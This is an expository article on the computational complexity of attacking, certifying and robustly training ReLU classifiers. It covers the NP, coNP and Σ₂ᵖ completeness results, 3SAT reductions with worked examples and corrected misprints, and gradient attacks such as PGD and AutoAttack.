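# The computational complexity of attacking, certifying and training robust ReLU classifiers

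## The problems and the complexity classes they fall into

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might label a photograph with the name of an object. Many classifiers are neural networks, and in many of these, a change to the input too small for a person to notice can change the label. Researchers have proposed defences against this for over a decade, and other researchers have broken many of them, often by slightly adjusting existing attacks.

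In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (ICML 2023) proved that an attacker who looks for a harmful change to a ReLU network's input faces an NP-complete problem. A defender who trains the network must find parameters that rule out such changes, and doing this around even one input is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Σ₂ᵖ contains NP, and most complexity theorists believe it is strictly larger. If they are right, the defender has the harder problem, at least in the worst case.

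### A two-pixel classifier

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is the function ReLU(x) = max(x, 0), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Marro and Lombardi define a ReLU network as anything composed of sums, multiplications by constants and ReLUs. Engineers usually use the layered form described in *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026). Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases), and then either applies ReLU to every entry or leaves the entries unchanged. The last layer produces one score per label. The classifier outputs the label with the highest score, choosing the first in the list if there is a tie.

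A toy version fits in a few lines. Let the input be the brightness of two neighbouring pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and let the labels be "flat" and "edge", in that order. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

At most one of h₁ and h₂ is positive, and their sum is the difference in brightness |x₁ − x₂|. The score for "edge" is h₁ + h₂, and the score for "flat" is a constant, t = 0.5. So the network outputs "edge" when the pixels differ by more than 0.5, and "flat" otherwise.

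The pixels of the input x = (0.6, 0.4) differ by 0.2, so the network answers "flat". The *perturbation ball* of radius ε around x contains every input within distance ε of x. Under the usual L∞ norm, these are the inputs whose coordinates each differ from those of x by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, an adversary can push the pixels apart to (0.7, 0.3) at most, a difference of 0.4. Every input in the ball is therefore still labelled "flat", and the network is *locally robust* at x. With ε = 0.2, the ball also contains (0.8, 0.2), where the difference is 0.6 and the network answers "edge". That point is an *adversarial example*. The label can change once ε exceeds 0.15.

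These definitions compare the network's outputs in the ball around x with its own output at x, so a network that mislabels x can still be locally robust there if it gives the whole ball the same wrong label. Robustness also has to be defined one input at a time, because a classifier that was locally robust at every point of a connected input space would give the same answer everywhere.

### Three questions about one ball

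Write B(x, ε) for the perturbation ball and f for the classifier. The symbol ∃ reads "there is" and ∀ reads "for all".

The **attack problem** fixes a network, an input and ε, and asks whether an adversarial example exists:

∃x′ ∈ B(x, ε): f(x′) ≠ f(x).

The **certification problem** takes the same three things and asks whether the network is locally robust:

∀x′ ∈ B(x, ε): f(x′) = f(x).

Each statement is the negation of the other. For the toy network at x = (0.6, 0.4), the answer to the attack problem is no at ε = 0.1 and yes at ε = 0.2, and the answers to the certification problem are the opposite.

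In the **robust training problem** the network's architecture is fixed but its parameters, written θ, are not. The question is whether some allowed setting makes the network locally robust at x:

∃θ: θ is valid, and ∀x′ ∈ B(x, ε): f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x).

Without the word "valid", the training problem would be trivial. Let the threshold t be the toy network's only parameter. Setting t = 10 makes the network label every input "flat", which is robust but useless. A *validity constraint* is a quick test of which parameter settings are allowed, and it rules out settings like this one. Suppose a valid t must label (1, 0) "edge" and (0.5, 0.5) "flat", which holds exactly when 0 ≤ t < 1. At ε = 0.2, the answer to the training problem is yes, because any t with 0.6 ≤ t < 1 works. At ε = 0.4, the answer is no, because the ball around (0.6, 0.4) contains both (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and every valid t gives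 those two points different labels.

(Marro and Lombardi's own formula joins validity and robustness with "implies" where the sentence above has "and". Taken literally, any invalid θ would satisfy it. The sense of the theorem needs "and".)

A person can solve the attack, certification and training problems by hand for a network with one parameter and two input pixels. Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the network.

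### NP, coNP and reductions

Complexity theory mostly studies *decision problems*, which are yes-or-no questions about an input of any length. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the input is a list of cities, the distances between them and a maximum trip length, and the question is whether some round trip through all the cities stays within that maximum. A decision problem belongs to the class **P** if some algorithm always answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³.

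A decision problem belongs to **NP** if every yes answer has a *certificate*, which is evidence of polynomial length that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For the travelling salesman problem, the certificate is a tour, which can be checked by adding up its distances. Membership in NP doesn't mean a problem is hard, since every problem in P is also in NP. Primality testing, for example, had been known to be in NP for decades when Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time algorithm for it in 2002.

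**coNP** contains the problems whose no answers have certificates. An example is "Does every round trip exceed the budget?" A single tour within the budget proves that the answer is no, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that would always establish a yes. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* recounts a case that illustrates the gap between finding a good tour and proving that none is better. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Proving that no shorter tour existed took until May 2004 and the equivalent of about 85 years of work by a single computer.

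The attack problem, which is in NP, and the certification problem, which is in coNP, take equally long to solve, because a program that always answers one correctly also answers the other if its yes and no are swapped. The two classes differ in the evidence available for a yes answer. An adversarial example is enough to prove that an attack exists, but there may be no short proof that none does. Most researchers believe that NP and coNP are different classes, though no one has proved it.

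Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using *reductions*. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B then gives a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A.

The usual reference point is **3SAT**. An instance is a list of clauses, each of which joins three literals with "or". A literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of values makes every clause true. For example,

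(a or b or c) and (not a or not b or c)

is satisfiable: set a to true and the other two to false.

Map colouring shows how a reduction works. The problem is to decide whether the countries on a map can be coloured red, green and blue so that no two neighbours match. The translation into 3SAT uses three variables for each country, one per colour. Each country gets the clause "red or green or blue". Each border gets one clause per colour, such as "France is not red or Spain is not red", with one literal repeated to bring the count to three. A map with n countries and m borders therefore becomes 3n variables and n + 3m clauses. Any valid colouring gives an assignment that satisfies all the clauses. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives a valid colouring if we pick, for each country, any colour marked true. So 3SAT is at least as hard as map colouring.

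A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* if it also belongs to the class. 3SAT and map colouring with three colours are both NP-complete. Lance Fortnow estimates in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that tens of thousands of problems are known to be NP-complete. Either all of them have polynomial-time algorithms or none does. To prove that a new problem is NP-complete, one shows that it is in NP and then reduces a known NP-complete problem *to* it. Beginners often do the reduction in the wrong direction.

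### One level up

Some questions seem to need more than one kind of quantifier. One example is whether a game in which several players each choose an action has a strong Nash equilibrium. This is a set of choices from which no group of players can jointly switch so that every member of the group gains. The question has the form "there is a set of choices such that, for all groups and all joint switches, somebody in the group fails to gain". Checking a proposed set of choices means searching through groups and switches, so the proposal alone is not a certificate that one can check quickly.

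**Σ₂ᵖ** (read "sigma-two-p") is the class of questions of the form "is there a y such that, for all z, a polynomial-time check passes?", where y and z have polynomial length. Marro and Lombardi, who give the strong Nash equilibrium as one of their examples, describe the class equivalently using an *oracle*, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question from some class in a single step. Σ₂ᵖ is NP with a checker that can query an oracle for NP. In the game, the checker receives the proposed choices, queries the oracle on whether some group could profit by switching, and accepts the choices if the answer is no.

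The same argument applies to the robust training problem. Given a candidate θ, the checker runs the validity test and then queries the oracle on the attack problem for f_θ. If no adversarial example exists, θ is a solution.

Adding more alternations gives higher classes, without limit. Σ₃ᵖ, for example, has the pattern "there is, for all, there is". Together these classes form the *polynomial hierarchy*, with P at the bottom, NP as the first level and Σ₂ᵖ as the second. Each level contains those below it. The standard conjecture is that all the levels are different, in which case the hierarchy is said not to collapse.

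The asymmetry between attack and defence depends only on the part of this conjecture that separates NP from coNP, because Σ₂ᵖ is strictly larger than NP exactly when NP and coNP differ. If every coNP statement had short certificates, a verifier could check a certificate in place of each "no" from the oracle, and Σ₂ᵖ would equal NP. Training is therefore harder than attacking exactly when robustness has no short proofs in general. Assuming P ≠ NP would not be enough to establish this. If P = NP, all three problems could be solved in polynomial time.

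### What completeness leaves open

P versus NP is still unsolved, as Fortnow confirmed on 3 December 2026. He believes the classes differ and expects no proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". The problem is hard partly because standard proof methods cannot settle it. Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them differ, so an argument that works equally well with every oracle must fail.

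Two results from the autumn of 2026 are close enough to P ≠ NP to be confused with it. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI both proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Theorists had treated this problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s, according to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026). The result concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which may be much weaker than ordinary computation.

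The other result bears more directly on what "NP-complete" means. In October OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many researchers had assumed and which says that 3SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0. In a post of 28 October on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives the new algorithm's running time, apart from polynomial factors, as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)). That still outgrows every polynomial, so the algorithm doesn't put 3SAT in P, but it shows that NP-completeness doesn't guarantee fully exponential time.

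Completeness also doesn't predict how long a particular instance will take. It describes the worst case as inputs grow without limit. Unless the classes coincide, every polynomial-time algorithm fails on *some* instances. How common those instances are is a separate question, which Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes as one of the field's central ones. People solved the Swedish tour, for example, though it is a large instance of an NP-complete problem. Fortnow notes more generally that P ≠ NP could be true while solvers still work well on the problems people care about.

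The same caution applies to neural networks, because Marro and Lombardi chose the networks in their proofs to encode hard formulas. They did not examine how likely ordinary training is to produce such networks. They acknowledge this, and argue that a worst-case result at least needs no assumptions about the data. The theorems don't establish whether the gap persists in trained networks, which has to be tested empirically.

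### Placing the three problems

The first result of this kind for ReLU networks came earlier, in *Reluplex* (2017), where Katz, Barrett and colleagues studied the verification of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input satisfies a property made up of linear constraints on a network's inputs and outputs. Their follow-up, *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), lists adversarial robustness among the properties that linear constraints can express.

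The attack problem is the special case of deciding whether the label changes inside a given ball. A special case of a hard problem can be easy, so the attack problem needed its own proof. Marro and Lombardi proved that it is also NP-complete. Certification is the complement of the attack problem, so it is coNP-complete.

The attack problem is in NP only if an adversarial example can serve as a short certificate. Katz and colleagues argued that one can guess the input and run it through the network. But their inputs are real numbers, which may need infinitely many digits, and Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noticed that the argument does not bound the length of the guess.

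Marro and Lombardi avoid this problem by working in *finite-precision* input spaces, where every input fits into the same fixed number of bits and any two different inputs are at least some minimum distance apart. Most image formats qualify, as do standard 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, but the set of all fractions between 0 and 1 does not. In such a space, an adversarial example fits into the same number of bits as the original input x, and checking it requires only measuring its distance from x and running the network once.

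At finite precision, the ball contains finitely many inputs, but there can still be too many to search exhaustively. If the toy classifier's pixel values can only be multiples of 0.1, the ball of radius 0.2 around (0.6, 0.4) holds 25 inputs. For a greyscale image of 784 pixels, the ball holds up to 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴, if each pixel can move one brightness step up or down.

Sälzer and Lange also found a repair that does not assume finite precision. Instead of guessing the input, they guess whether each ReLU is active (passing its value through) or inactive (returning zero). Once these states are fixed, the network is a linear function and the remaining problem is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one of polynomial length, so a short witness exists and the NP result for ReLU networks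 does not depend on finite precision. Assuming finite precision makes the result more general, because the simple certificate then works for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, whether or not it is made of ReLUs.

The table gives the three problems with their classes. Its last column assumes that NP ≠ coNP.

| Problem | Given | Statement to decide | Class | Short certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
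| Attack | network f, input x, radius ε | ∃x′ ∈ B(x, ε): f(x′) ≠ f(x) | NP-complete | for yes: the adversarial example |
| Certification | network f, input x, radius ε | ∀x′ ∈ B(x, ε): f(x′) = f(x) | coNP-complete | for no: the adversarial example |
| Robust training | architecture, input x, radius ε, validity constraint | ∃θ: θ is valid, and ∀x′ ∈ B(x, ε): f_θ(x′) = f_θ(x) | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | in general, for neither answer |

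## Why finding an adversarial input is NP-complete

The proof that the attack problem is NP-complete has two parts, membership in NP and a reduction from 3SAT. The reduction is harder to get right, and two published versions contain slips.

### Checking an attack

If inputs have finite precision, the adversarial example itself serves as the certificate. Checking it by running the network takes polynomial time because a ReLU network multiplies its values only by constants, so each layer adds a limited number of digits. If a network could square its values, the number of digits could double at every layer.

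Over the real numbers, the certificate is Sälzer and Lange's list of which ReLUs are active. The two-pixel classifier, which answers "edge" when ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) exceeds 0.5, shows how a checker uses it. Take the input (0.6, 0.4) with ε = 0.2, and guess that the first ReLU is active and the second is not. The score for "edge" is then just x₁ − x₂, and an adversarial example with this pattern is any solution of

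0.4 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.8, 0.2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.6, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, x₁ − x₂ > 0.5.

Every condition is linear, but linear programming does not allow strict inequalities, so the checker maximises x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, the margin by which "edge" wins, and tests whether the maximum is positive. Here it is 0.1, at the point (0.8, 0.2), so an attack exists. At ε = 0.1 the same guess gives a maximum of −0.1, and the other three patterns do worse, so there is no attack. With more than two labels, the certificate also specifies the winning label.

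The certificate needs one bit per ReLU, and checking it means solving one linear program. Without a certificate, an algorithm may have to try every pattern of bits. The toy network has 4 patterns, and each of the 300-ReLU collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied has 2³⁰⁰. But Sälzer and Lange point out that trying every pattern takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. The difficulty of attacking therefore comes from the number of ReLUs, not from the infinite number of inputs in the ball.

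Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that this argument is the simplest case of a theorem that Sontag proved in 1985. The theorem concerns statements about real numbers that use only addition, comparison and multiplication by constants. One can write a ReLU network as such a statement, with a length proportional to the size of the network, so the theorem puts any question of the form "is there an input such that…" in NP.

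### The first translation from 3SAT

To prove hardness, we turn every 3SAT formula into a network and a ball, so that the ball contains an adversarial example exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Katz and colleagues had done something close to this for their more general problem, in which one may impose any linear constraints on the inputs and outputs. Their network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes the negation of x as 1 − x. For a clause whose literals have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, it computes

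1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃),

which is 0 if all three literals are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. The ReLU prevents a clause with two or three true literals from counting more than once. A last node adds up the clauses, and the output constraint requires the total to equal the number of clauses, m.

This works if every input is 0 or 1. But linear constraints can only confine an input to the interval from 0 to 1, and the construction fails for fractional inputs. For example, the formula that contains all eight clauses on the variables a, b and c, one for each way of negating them, is unsatisfiable because every assignment makes exactly one clause false. Setting all three variables to true falsifies (not a or not b or not c). But if every input is ½, every literal also has the value ½, so the literals of each clause add up to 1.5 and each clause outputs 1. The total is 8, as if the formula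 were satisfiable.

Katz and colleagues added a component to exclude fractional inputs. For a small number δ, it computes ReLU(δ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + δ), and they required the result to lie between 0 and δ. Sälzer and Lange noticed that every x between 0 and 1 passes, whereas Katz and colleagues believed that only inputs within δ of 0 or 1 would. With δ = 0.1 and x = ½, for instance, both terms are 0. Sälzer and Lange instead use ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1.

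With this change, the theorem about linear constraints holds. The repaired proof does not directly apply to attacks, though, because it requires several outputs to take exact values at once, whereas an attack succeeds if one score overtakes another anywhere in the ball. Proving that finding an attack is hard requires a network on which fractional inputs give the attacker no advantage, even without extra constraints.

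### A network that counts satisfied clauses

Wurm gives such a network. Each variable a has one input, z_a, from which the network computes a value for the literal a and another for its negation, written ¬a:

value of a = 2·ReLU(z_a − ½) − 2·ReLU(z_a − 1)

value of ¬a = 2·ReLU(½ − z_a) − 2·ReLU(−z_a)

The value of a is 0 when z_a is at most ½, rises linearly to 1 at z_a = 1, and stays there. The value of ¬a is 1 when z_a is at most 0, falls linearly to 0 at z_a = ½, and stays there. At most one of the two is positive for any z_a, and both are 0 at z_a = ½.

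For each clause, the network adds the values of the three literals to get a sum s and caps it at 1:

value of the clause = ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1).

The output M(z) is the sum of the clause values. If every input is 0 or 1, M(z) is the number of clauses that the assignment satisfies. A formula with n variables and m clauses gives a network with 4n + 2m + 1 ReLUs, and the network can be constructed in linear time.

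To turn this into a classifier, we give the label "unsatisfied" the constant score m − ½ and the label "satisfied" the score M(z), so the classifier outputs "satisfied" when M(z) > m − ½. We centre the perturbation ball at (½, …, ½) with radius ε = ½, so it contains exactly the inputs whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. At the centre every literal is 0, so M is 0 and the label is "unsatisfied". An adversarial example is therefore any point in the ball where M exceeds m − ½.

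### A satisfiable formula and an unsatisfiable one

For example, the formula (a or b or c) and (¬a or ¬b or c) has two clauses, so the threshold is 1.5. The table shows how the network processes four inputs (z_a, z_b, z_c).

| | (½, ½, ½) | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| ¬a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ¬b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
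| ¬c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| a or b or c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| ¬a or ¬b or c | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| M | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Label | unsatisfied | unsatisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

The attack succeeds at (1, 0, 0), the satisfying assignment that sets a to true and the other two variables to false. It also succeeds at (0.7, 0.3, 0.7), which is not an assignment. But rounding each coordinate to the nearer of 0 and 1 gives (1, 0, 1), which satisfies both clauses.

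Now take the formula with all eight clauses on three variables. The threshold is 7.5.

| Clause | (½, ½, ½) | (1, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0.3, 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a or b or c | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| a or b or ¬c | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| a or ¬b or c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a or ¬b or ¬c | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| ¬a or b or c | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| ¬a or b or ¬c | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ¬a or ¬b or c | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| ¬a or ¬b or ¬c | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
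| M | 0 | 7 | 4.6 |

The other seven assignments also score 7, since each falsifies exactly one clause. The centre, which was a counterexample to the original construction, scores 0. But to show that the network is robust, we must also rule out all of the infinitely many fractional inputs.

Wurm does this by rounding any input z, replacing each coordinate greater than ½ with 1 and every other coordinate with 0. Suppose a clause is false at the rounded point. If it contains a, then z_a must be at most ½, so a has value 0 at z. If it contains ¬a, then z_a must be greater than ½, so ¬a has value 0 at z. All three literals therefore have value 0 at z, and the clause adds nothing to M(z). Every other clause adds at most 1, so M(z) is at most the number of clauses that the rounded assignment satisfies. For the formula with eight clauses, M never exceeds 7, and the network is locally robust at the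 centre.

The same argument proves the general result. If a formula is satisfiable, any satisfying assignment is a point in the ball where M equals m, and the label there differs from the label at the centre. Conversely, if z is an adversarial example, then M(z) is greater than m − ½, so the rounded assignment satisfies more than m − ½ clauses. The number of satisfied clauses is a whole number, so it must be m, and the rounded assignment satisfies the formula. An algorithm for the attack problem therefore decides 3SAT.

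This proof needs only inputs whose coordinates are 0, ½ or 1, so it works for real inputs and for any finite-precision format that includes these three numbers. An error of less than ½ in computing the score would also not change the answer to the attack problem, because M is m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if it isn't.

The construction also suggests that the difficulty lies in satisfying the last clauses. If each clause involves three different variables, a random assignment satisfies seven eighths of the clauses on average, so an attacker can easily raise the score most of the way to the threshold. But the label changes only when every clause is satisfied, and a high score does not guarantee that a satisfying assignment is nearby or even exists.

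An attacker needs to find an adversarial example, not just decide whether one exists, but this adds little to the complexity. If inputs have finite precision, the attacker can build an example bit by bit, asking whether some adversarial example has 0 as its first bit, fixing that bit according to the answer, and then asking about the next. Each question is in NP, so it can be translated into an instance of the decision problem, which is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for the decision problem would therefore also give a fast way to find an adversarial example.

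### The step functions of Marro and Lombardi

Marro and Lombardi use the same ball and also reduce from 3SAT, but they build their network from logic gates. Let μ be the smallest distance between two different inputs in the finite-precision space. They define two step functions:

step₀(x) = (ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − μ)) / μ

step₁(x) = (ReLU(x + μ) − ReLU(x)) / μ

The first function is 0 for x ≤ 0 and 1 for x ≥ μ. The second, step₁, is 0 for x ≤ −μ and 1 for x ≥ 0. Both take fractional values in between, but the gates never receive inputs in those gaps. If x and y are each 0 or 1, their conjunction is step₁(x + y − 2), and similar formulas give "or" and comparisons such as "greater than".

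The network first converts each coordinate to true if it is greater than ½ and to false otherwise. It then evaluates the formula on these truth values and outputs 1 if the formula is true. At the centre, (½, …, ½), every coordinate counts as false, so the network would output 1 there if the all-false assignment satisfied the formula. To prevent this, the network tests for that exact point and always outputs 0 there. The all-false assignment is still covered, because the point (0, …, 0) also represents it.

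Three of the definitions contain misprints, which matter to anyone who wants to implement the construction:

| Function | As printed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| or(x, y) | step₁(x + y) | step₁(x + y − 1) |
| gt(x, k), "x is greater than k" | step₀(x, k) | step₀(x − k) |
| bin(x), the truth values of all coordinates | or(isT(x₁), …, isT(xₙ)) | (isT(x₁), …, isT(xₙ)) |

The printed definition of or gives or(0, 0) = step₁(0) = 1. Every clause would then be true, so even the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses would give a network with an adversarial example. The printed bin(x) also merges n truth values into one, but the next step needs them separately. Both errors appear in the preprint and in Marro and Lombardi's published conference version. The proof works with the corrected definitions.

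One of the paper's auxiliary rules is also too strong. Under this rule, the smallest gap between different sums of numbers from two finite-precision spaces is the smaller of the two spaces' gaps. But if the spaces are {0, ½} and {0, ⅓}, the sums include ⅓ and ½, which are only ⅙ apart. This doesn't affect the theorem, because the proof applies its step functions only to whole numbers and to differences between a coordinate and ½.

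Either network can be used to prove the attack problem hard, but Wurm's is simpler and covers more cases. The step functions in the other network require a smallest gap μ between input values, and their slope is 1/μ, so finer inputs require larger weights. On a grid with a spacing of 1/256, the slope is 256. The literals in Wurm's network have a slope of 2 at any precision.

### Targets, norms and slower classifiers

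In a *targeted* attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Marro and Lombardi show that deciding whether such an attack exists is also NP-complete. The problem is in NP because the checker only has to test for that label. It is NP-hard because the networks above have two labels, so any attack on them already has only one possible target.

They prove the same for every Lᵖ norm, which measures the size of a perturbation by adding up the p-th powers of the changes and taking the p-th root. With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean distance. Under this norm a ball of radius ½ no longer contains the points that stand for assignments, which lie at a distance of √n/2 from the centre. Marro and Lombardi keep the radius and move the points closer. For four variables and Euclidean distance, they can use ¼ and ¾ in place of 0 and 1, which puts every point at a distance of exactly ½. Their step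 functions treat ¾ as fully true, so the formula still gets the right answer. (Their appendix places these points in a smaller ball than the one that contains them; the radius there should be ½.)

In Wurm's network, the value of a literal at ¾ is only ½, so enlarging the ball is easier. A radius of n/2 is enough to include every assignment for any p ≥ 1. The larger ball also contains inputs with coordinates below 0 or above 1, but the rounding argument still applies to them.

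With finite precision, the altered input is a valid certificate under any of these norms, but with real inputs, the linear program must also express the shape of the ball. This is easy for the L∞ norm and for the L¹ norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Earlier, Wurm (2024) studied a wider family of robustness questions under these two distances in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, and found that most are in P or at most in NP when the activation functions are piecewise linear.

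The attack problem stays NP-complete if one allows every classifier that runs in polynomial time. It is still NP-hard because ReLU networks are among these classifiers, and it is still in NP because the same certificate works with finite precision. Marro and Lombardi also give a general bound that covers slower classifiers. Suppose that deciding whether f(x) = y, for a given input x and label y, is a problem in some class A. With finite precision, attacking f is then in NPᴬ, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time with an oracle for A. The certificate is the adversarial input x′, and the checker uses the oracle to find the labels of x and x′.

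Attacking a classifier is at most one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy than running it. For example, if a classifier's labelling problem is in NP, attacking it is in Σ₂ᵖ. A designer therefore can't make attacks more than one level harder than classification, and attacks may not be harder at all. A slow classifier that gives every input the same label has no adversarial examples, so deciding whether it can be attacked is trivial.

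### Why some robustness proofs must be long

Certification is the complement of the attack problem, so it is coNP-complete. In the reduction, the network built from a formula is locally robust at the centre exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula, so a proof of robustness there also proves the formula unsatisfiable.

Suppose every robust network had a polynomial-length proof of robustness that a program could check in polynomial time. Then every unsatisfiable formula would also have a short proof, obtained by translating the formula into a network and proving the network robust, and NP would equal coNP. So if NP and coNP differ, then in any format whose proofs can be checked in polynomial time, no fixed polynomial in the size of the network bounds the length of the shortest proof for every robust network. More computing time to search for proofs would not make them shorter.

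Some robust networks still have short proofs of robustness. For the network with eight clauses, the rounding argument and a check of eight assignments are enough. A method that doesn't use information about how the network was built might instead go through the activation patterns and show that the linear program for each one has no solution. With 29 ReLUs, this network has up to 2²⁹ patterns, or about 537 million, although many of them are impossible. Most of the effort in designing verifiers goes into avoiding this enumeration.

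Papers often describe verification as NP-complete. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), for example, credits Katz and colleagues with showing that robustness verification is NP-complete. Their theorem is about whether some input satisfies a set of constraints, which is the attacker's kind of question. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) likewise uses "verification" for a problem in which the certificate is an input. This loose wording is harmless for discussing running time, but it is misleading about proofs, because if certification were in NP, every robust network would have a short proof of its robustness.

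The difference affects how much a user has to trust the software. Anyone can confirm an attack by running the network on the altered input, even if the program that found it is unreliable. A bare report that no attack exists is only as reliable as the verifier. Katz and colleagues ran their verifier in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, and had it check the accumulated error every 5,000 steps. They also planned to make the verifier produce proofs that a separate program can check.

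## Running attacks and verifiers on trained networks

To find out whether a trained network is robust at some input, engineers usually start with an attack, because it takes the least compute and a single adversarial example proves that the network is not robust there. If the attack finds nothing, they run an incomplete verifier, which quickly computes a bound on the network's outputs and may prove robustness. If the bound is too loose, they run a complete verifier, which splits the problem into smaller cases until it has an answer or runs out of time.

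An annual competition provides the best public record of how well this works. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compares thirteen tools on standard problems. One of them, SuperSimple, is a minimal baseline that performs only the first two steps. Comparing it with the winner, α,β-CROWN, gives a rough idea of what the more elaborate methods add.

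### Gradient attacks

An attacker who knows a network's parameters can compute in which direction to change the input. Let g(x′) be the highest score of any wrong label at x′, minus the score of the original label. Apart from ties, an adversarial example is a point in the perturbation ball where g is positive. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made the standard attack in 2018, searches for such a point as follows:

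1. Start at the original input x or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of g, which gives the slope of g in each coordinate. This takes about as long as running the network a few times.
3. Raise each coordinate by a fixed step α if its slope is positive, and lower it by α if its slope is negative.
4. If a coordinate has left the ball or the range of valid pixel values, move it back to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
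5. Stop if the label has changed. Otherwise return to step 2.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one update is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇g(x⁽ᵗ⁾))).

(The word "descent" comes from the equivalent description in which the attacker minimises −g.)

For the two-pixel classifier, g = |x₁ − x₂| − 0.5. At (0.6, 0.4), g has slope +1 in x₁ and −1 in x₂. With ε = 0.2 and α = 0.05, the attack passes through (0.65, 0.35), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.75, 0.25), and reaches an adversarial example at (0.8, 0.2) on the fourth step. With ε = 0.1, it reaches (0.7, 0.3) on the second step, and the projection undoes every step after that.

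PGD can get stuck at a local maximum and miss an adversarial example. Suppose the original input is (0.55, 0.45) and ε = 0.25. The ball contains the adversarial example (0.8, 0.2), but about 32% of random starting points have x₂ > x₁. From there the gradient leads to (0.3, 0.7), where the pixels differ by only 0.4 and the label is still "flat". Attackers therefore restart from new random points. The probability that five independent starts all fail is about 0.3%. Restarts can require a lot of computation on larger networks. For example, one VNN-COMP benchmark used 100 steps of PGD from each of 1,000 starting points to screen out images that were easy to attack.

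Restarts don't help much if the gradient carries no useful information. The network that counts satisfied clauses, from the reduction in the previous section, is an extreme case. At the centre of the ball every slope is 0 under the usual software convention for the kink of a ReLU, so PGD never moves. A random start gets it moving, but if z_a is above ½, the literal ¬a has the value 0 and keeps it under small changes, so a gradient step never lowers z_a. Likewise, a step never raises a coordinate that is below ½. Each coordinate therefore stays on the side where it started, and the attack can succeed only if the starting point already rounds to a satisfying assignment. On this network, PGD is no better than guessing assignments at random, which would take about 2¹⁰⁰ guesses for a formula with 100 variables and one satisfying assignment.

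Gradients can also vanish because of rounding. Many implementations of PGD replace g with the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the original label. If that label's score exceeds the others by 200, the other labels have probabilities below 10⁻⁸⁶. In 32-bit arithmetic these become 0, and so does the gradient. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant is enough to cause this, and it doesn't change any label.

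### AutoAttack and gradient-free search

A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, and a researcher who tests a new defence may not notice that the attack is badly tuned. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack to reduce this risk. It runs four attacks in turn, each on the inputs where the previous ones failed, and needs no tuning by the user.

The first two attacks are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with large steps, and when progress stalls they halve the step and return to the best point found so far. One uses the cross-entropy loss. The other divides g by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all the scores by a constant has no effect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the nearest point at which the label changes. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image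 and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's scores, so it still works when the gradients are useless.

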